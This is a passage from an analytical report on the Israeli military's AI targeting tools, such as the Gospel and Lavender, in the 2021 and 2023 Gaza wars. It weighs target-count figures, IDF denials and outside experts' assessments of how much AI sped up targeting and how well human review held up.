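Software had contributed to the bank for years, although the claim also implies that people made the first list and machines made the second. Former military leaders told The Washington Post that by early 2021 Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years. The Gospel won an innovation award in 2020, the same year the unit developed Lavender. According to Brumfiel, about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in the 2021 war came from the Gospel. The Unit 8200 officer's figure of 450 for the same war is higher, probably because he was counting all of the unit's data science tools.

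Kingsley describes the AI system that the IDF adopted after 7 October as unproven. Parts of it were more than two years old and had been used in one short war, but the IDF had never used them on so many low-ranking people or with so few checks. AI's role grew in 2023, but AI had already helped build the target bank that ran low.

This history helps explain the pre-war claim by the colonel in charge of the bank that the IDF could produce targets faster than it attacked them. By Kochavi's figures, output would have had to grow by more than a third after 2021 for that to be true in another war of the same size, and to more than quadruple to keep up with the attacks in the first 35 days of the 2023 war. Later reports of depletion suggest that the IDF had prepared for a repeat of 2021.

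The IDF may be unable to calculate how many targets AI supplied. Before the war, intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told The Washington Post, adding that even the person who prepared the report may not have known the difference.

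## What does the Israeli military deny, and what do outside experts conclude?

The IDF has repeatedly denied that software chooses whom or what it bombs. In its main statements on the subject, it does not deny that its target bank ran low in 2023. Most outside experts think AI sped up Israeli targeting, and several doubt that the targeting improved, but few of them have evidence beyond the press reports.

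### The 12,000 targets

Early in the war, on 2 November 2023, the IDF announced that its Military Intelligence Directorate was using AI and automated tools to "produce reliable targets quickly and accurately", as The Times of Israel's *IDF says it’s using AI to quickly identify and strike new Hamas* reported. The announcement gave a figure of 12,000 targets, which some later accounts describe as targets identified and others as targets struck.

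The 12,000 figure counts targets that the IDF had struck. The Times of Israel used the word "struck", and Defense Mirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked*, which summarised the Israeli Air Force's social media post, used "attacked". Ynetnews is one likely source of the confusion, because its headline said 12,000 targets were "identified" while its text said 12,000 were struck. The announcement's figure for newly identified targets was 1,200.

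The Washington Post later wrote that the Gospel had helped the IDF bomb all 12,000 targets. Defense Mirror instead credits a joint effort by military intelligence, the air force, the navy and the Southern Command. Neither report from the time states how much the software contributed.

The military's figures for new targets are too far apart to describe the same thing:

| Where the figure appeared | Period | New targets | Average per day |
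|---|---|---|---|
| The Jerusalem Post (90% of 11,000 struck) | 7 October to 2 November 2023 | 9,900 | 367 |
| The Times of Israel | Ground offensive, from 27 October to 2 November | 1,200 | 171 |
| Ynetnews | Not stated | Not stated | 150 |
| Defense Mirror | "During the fighting", if from 7 October | 1,200 | 44 |
| IDF, April 2024 | First six months of the war | 3,600 | 20 |

The last row comes from the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024). According to a footnote, the Intelligence Directorate's target centre marked the 3,600 targets during the war, in addition to those marked earlier. That is about one new target for every nine struck from the air, close to the one in ten in the November announcement.

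These counts are probably incomplete. The IDF calls the 3,600 "potential threats", a category that may leave out many buildings, and Kingsley's sources said officers in many other units drew up their own lists. The official who gave the 90% figure may have included targets from those lists. If the counts were complete, the target centre could have replaced only a small part of what the air force bombed, with or without AI.

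### What the IDF denies

After +972 Magazine published its investigation of Lavender in April 2024, the IDF told The Guardian that it used no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts who is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said IDF directives require analysts to check independently that every target is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

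The IDF published a longer account in June 2024 and updated it on 19 October 2026, the month after the documentary *NAZA* appeared. In it, the IDF says it is "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. In December 2024, the IDF told The Washington Post that the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate.

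Between them, these statements deny that:

- software selects targets or orders strikes on its own;
- Lavender is a list of people whom officers may kill;
- an analyst may identify a target on the word of Lavender or the Gospel alone;
- commanders may approve strikes by category, without assessing each one.

The IDF does not deny using AI to find targets faster, and boasted of doing so in November 2023. Opinio Juris points out that it also does not explicitly deny that some officers spent only 20 seconds checking a name. Most of its denials concern what the rules require or forbid. The soldiers who spoke to the press described what officers did, so both sides could be telling the truth if officers broke the rules or their commanders relaxed them.

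The IDF's silence about the target bank is weak evidence that the bank ran low, because the IDF was answering accusations that it had broken the law and handed decisions to machines, not that it was short of targets. The closest report to a contrary account is a November 2023 Ynetnews article, which said the targeting directorate had tripled its list since the start of the war. That list may have included targets the IDF had already bombed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more targets were left to strike. For example, a list of 4,000 would triple to 12,000, exactly the number struck by then. Ynetnews also reported that the scope of the war caught the directorate off guard, and that Military Intelligence had never rehearsed a full war against Hamas.

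### The lecture by "Col. Yoav"

In February 2023, an IDF officer publicly described a system much like the one whose existence the IDF denied in April 2024. The commander of Unit 8200's AI centre, introduced only as Colonel Yoav, said at Tel Aviv University that one of the unit's most significant tools "knows how to locate dangerous people" when given a list of people already incriminated. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the tool did in seconds what would once have taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

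Ynetnews translated him differently. In its version, the tool finds dangerous individuals "from a pool of people fed to the system", and in the 2021 war it picked out the leaders of rocket units from among known militants. The difference matters because a program that sorts known militants could reasonably be described as a database, while one that starts with known militants and finds others is making predictions.

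Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, studied the presentation for a September 2024 report that supports the second version. The group quotes the officer as describing a tool "for finding new terrorists", and believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. It identifies the method as "positive unlabeled learning", in which engineers label only the people they believe to be militants. The algorithm then rates everyone else by their resemblance to those people, much as Abraham's sources said Lavender does. Because the unlabelled group includes both civilians and undiscovered militants, it is hard to measure how often such a program wrongly flags a civilian.

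The IDF could defend its April wording in two ways. It may have stopped using the tool, although The Washington Post's sources describe soldiers acting on Lavender's predictions during the war. Or it may use "identifies" only for an analyst's final finding that a person is a lawful target. That would explain the first half of the denial but not the second, because a score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction in the ordinary sense. The denial is probably untrue as worded. In its longer account, the IDF does not repeat it and rejects only the claim that its tools select targets "autonomously".

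Yoav also said in the lecture that the unit's AI tools had produced 200 new targets during the 11-day war in 2021, or about 18 a day. That is less than a fifth of the 100 a day that Kochavi gave for the whole Targets Administrative Division.

### A recommendation is not a decision

The IDF's best argument is that its software only recommends targets for analysts to examine. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a translation of the IDF's website saying that the Gospel "produces a recommendation for the researcher". An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander can each reject that recommendation. If they all do their jobs properly, a bad recommendation wastes an analyst's time but harms nobody. The IDF adds that the tools work only with intelligence it already holds, so an analyst could in principle have found the same targets by hand.

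Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser whose output estimates NPR reported, describes the process similarly. Opinio Juris cites an article in which Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, call the tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting. Recommendations go to a "target room", where lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine them and sometimes send them back.

In the same Opinio Juris article, war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott doubts that the target room had enough time for each target. Mimran had said that at most 50 lawyers were available, and Elliott assumes that about 10 were on duty at once. The air force says it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, which would have given each lawyer on duty about 17 minutes per target. The IDF's lower count of 2,687 targets in five days would have given them 27 minutes.

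Many of the first targets came from the bank and had already passed a legal review, so they needed less time. As the bank emptied, a growing share of targets would have needed a first review at a similar pace. This therefore made the IDF's safeguards harder to maintain while the IDF came to depend on them more.

Elliott concludes that the IDF correctly describes what the tools were designed to do, while the anonymous officers describe how people used them after 7 October. Cox, an academic and former military lawyer, objected beneath the article that armies need not have a lawyer review every target, and that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily. The first objection may be right about armies in general, but it is a weaker defence of the IDF, because The Washington Post's sources said the IDF's own procedure required a lawyer to validate each target before it entered the bank.

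The IDF says it aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's own finding. A high rate of agreement could mean that the software is good, or that analysts have stopped questioning it. RUSI noted that the IDF had not explained what happens when the recommendation and the finding differ.

### Experts with evidence of their own

Among the outside assessments, only Human Rights Watch's includes documentary evidence. In May 2024 the group found data that the IDF had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. For each of the IDF's 620 sectors of Gaza, the data gave population figures, civilian movements, the presence of Israeli troops and the number of attacks so far. The population figures matched a census about 10 years old. The data resembled press descriptions of the system that tracked evacuation through mobile phones,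 but the group could not confirm what the data was for.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the evacuation system, the Gospel, Lavender and the tracking program "Where's Daddy?" all rely on faulty data or inexact approximations. For example, phone masts give only a rough location, and many people could not charge their phones after Israel cut Gaza's electricity. The leaked data supports the criticism of the evacuation system, but for Lavender and the Gospel the group relied mainly on press reports, the lecture and Sariel's book. It could not document when or where the IDF used any of the four tools, so its findings are relevant to how well the IDF estimated risks to civilians but do not show how many targets AI supplied.

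Mimran knows the system from his work for the military. "For pace, it's a game-changer," he told The Washington Post, but he does not think the tools improved the quality of targeting. His doubt about quality carries some weight because he defends the IDF's procedures elsewhere. He still believes that Western militaries must adopt AI to compete with China.

Israeli military intelligence briefed Blaise Misztal, a vice-president of JINSA, on the technology in 2021. In remarks the Post published 14 months into the war, he argued that the faster Israel finds and destroys the enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. That would follow if the enemy had a fixed number of targets and the army stopped after hitting them all. But the IDF widened its definition of a target on the first day of this war, so faster targeting could also mean more bombing.

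### Experts who rely on published reports

Noah Sylvia of RUSI changed his mind as new reports appeared. In his first RUSI analysis, he thought it unlikely that the Gospel created finished targets, because that would require software to weigh many kinds of intelligence and commanders to trust the result. He thought the software more probably sorted intelligence and people created the targets. After the Lavender investigation, he wrote in his July 2024 RUSI paper, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, that the new reporting had challenged many assumptions.

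He still held that nobody could verify the claims without full access to the IDF's systems. But he thought it clear that the IDF had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it. He cited reports that checks took under a minute, and the number of strikes, which seemed too high for people to have analysed each target thoroughly. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, reached the same conclusion, and the IDF had still not allowed access. The number of strikes is weaker evidence than he suggests, since many of the targets could have come from the pre-war bank.

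Sylvia also described the depletion five months before the American newspapers did. He wrote in the RUSI article that the IDF "apparently" moved towards "dynamic" strikes as it exhausted the targets in its bank. In these strikes, forces find and attack targets in real time, often under looser rules and with less time to estimate civilian deaths. He gave no source for the shift. The usual claim is that AI made up for the shortage, but in his account faster strikes did, not necessarily with AI. He added that outsiders did not know whether the IDF used machine learning in such strikes.

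Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Washington Post that AI is too inaccurate for life-and-death decisions, and noted that carmakers had failed for a decade to make self-driving software fully reliable. Human analysts make mistakes too, so the useful comparison is between their error rate and the software's, but the IDF has published neither.

Human Rights Watch and the legal researcher Marta Bo warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Human Rights Watch cites studies that found people sometimes keep relying on such output even when other information contradicts it. If Israeli analysts behaved this way, the IDF's requirement for human approval protected civilians less than its statements suggest. No outside researcher has been able to test whether they did.

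Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attributes the high death toll to a combination of causes. He told The Washington Post that the IDF had accepted more civilian deaths per strike, while AI sped up the strikes and raised doubts about their accuracy. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, considers it clear that AI is increasingly used in targeting, but thinks the destruction might have been the same without it. That conflicts with Ben Daniel's claim that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without AI, and neither side has the figures to settle the disagreement.
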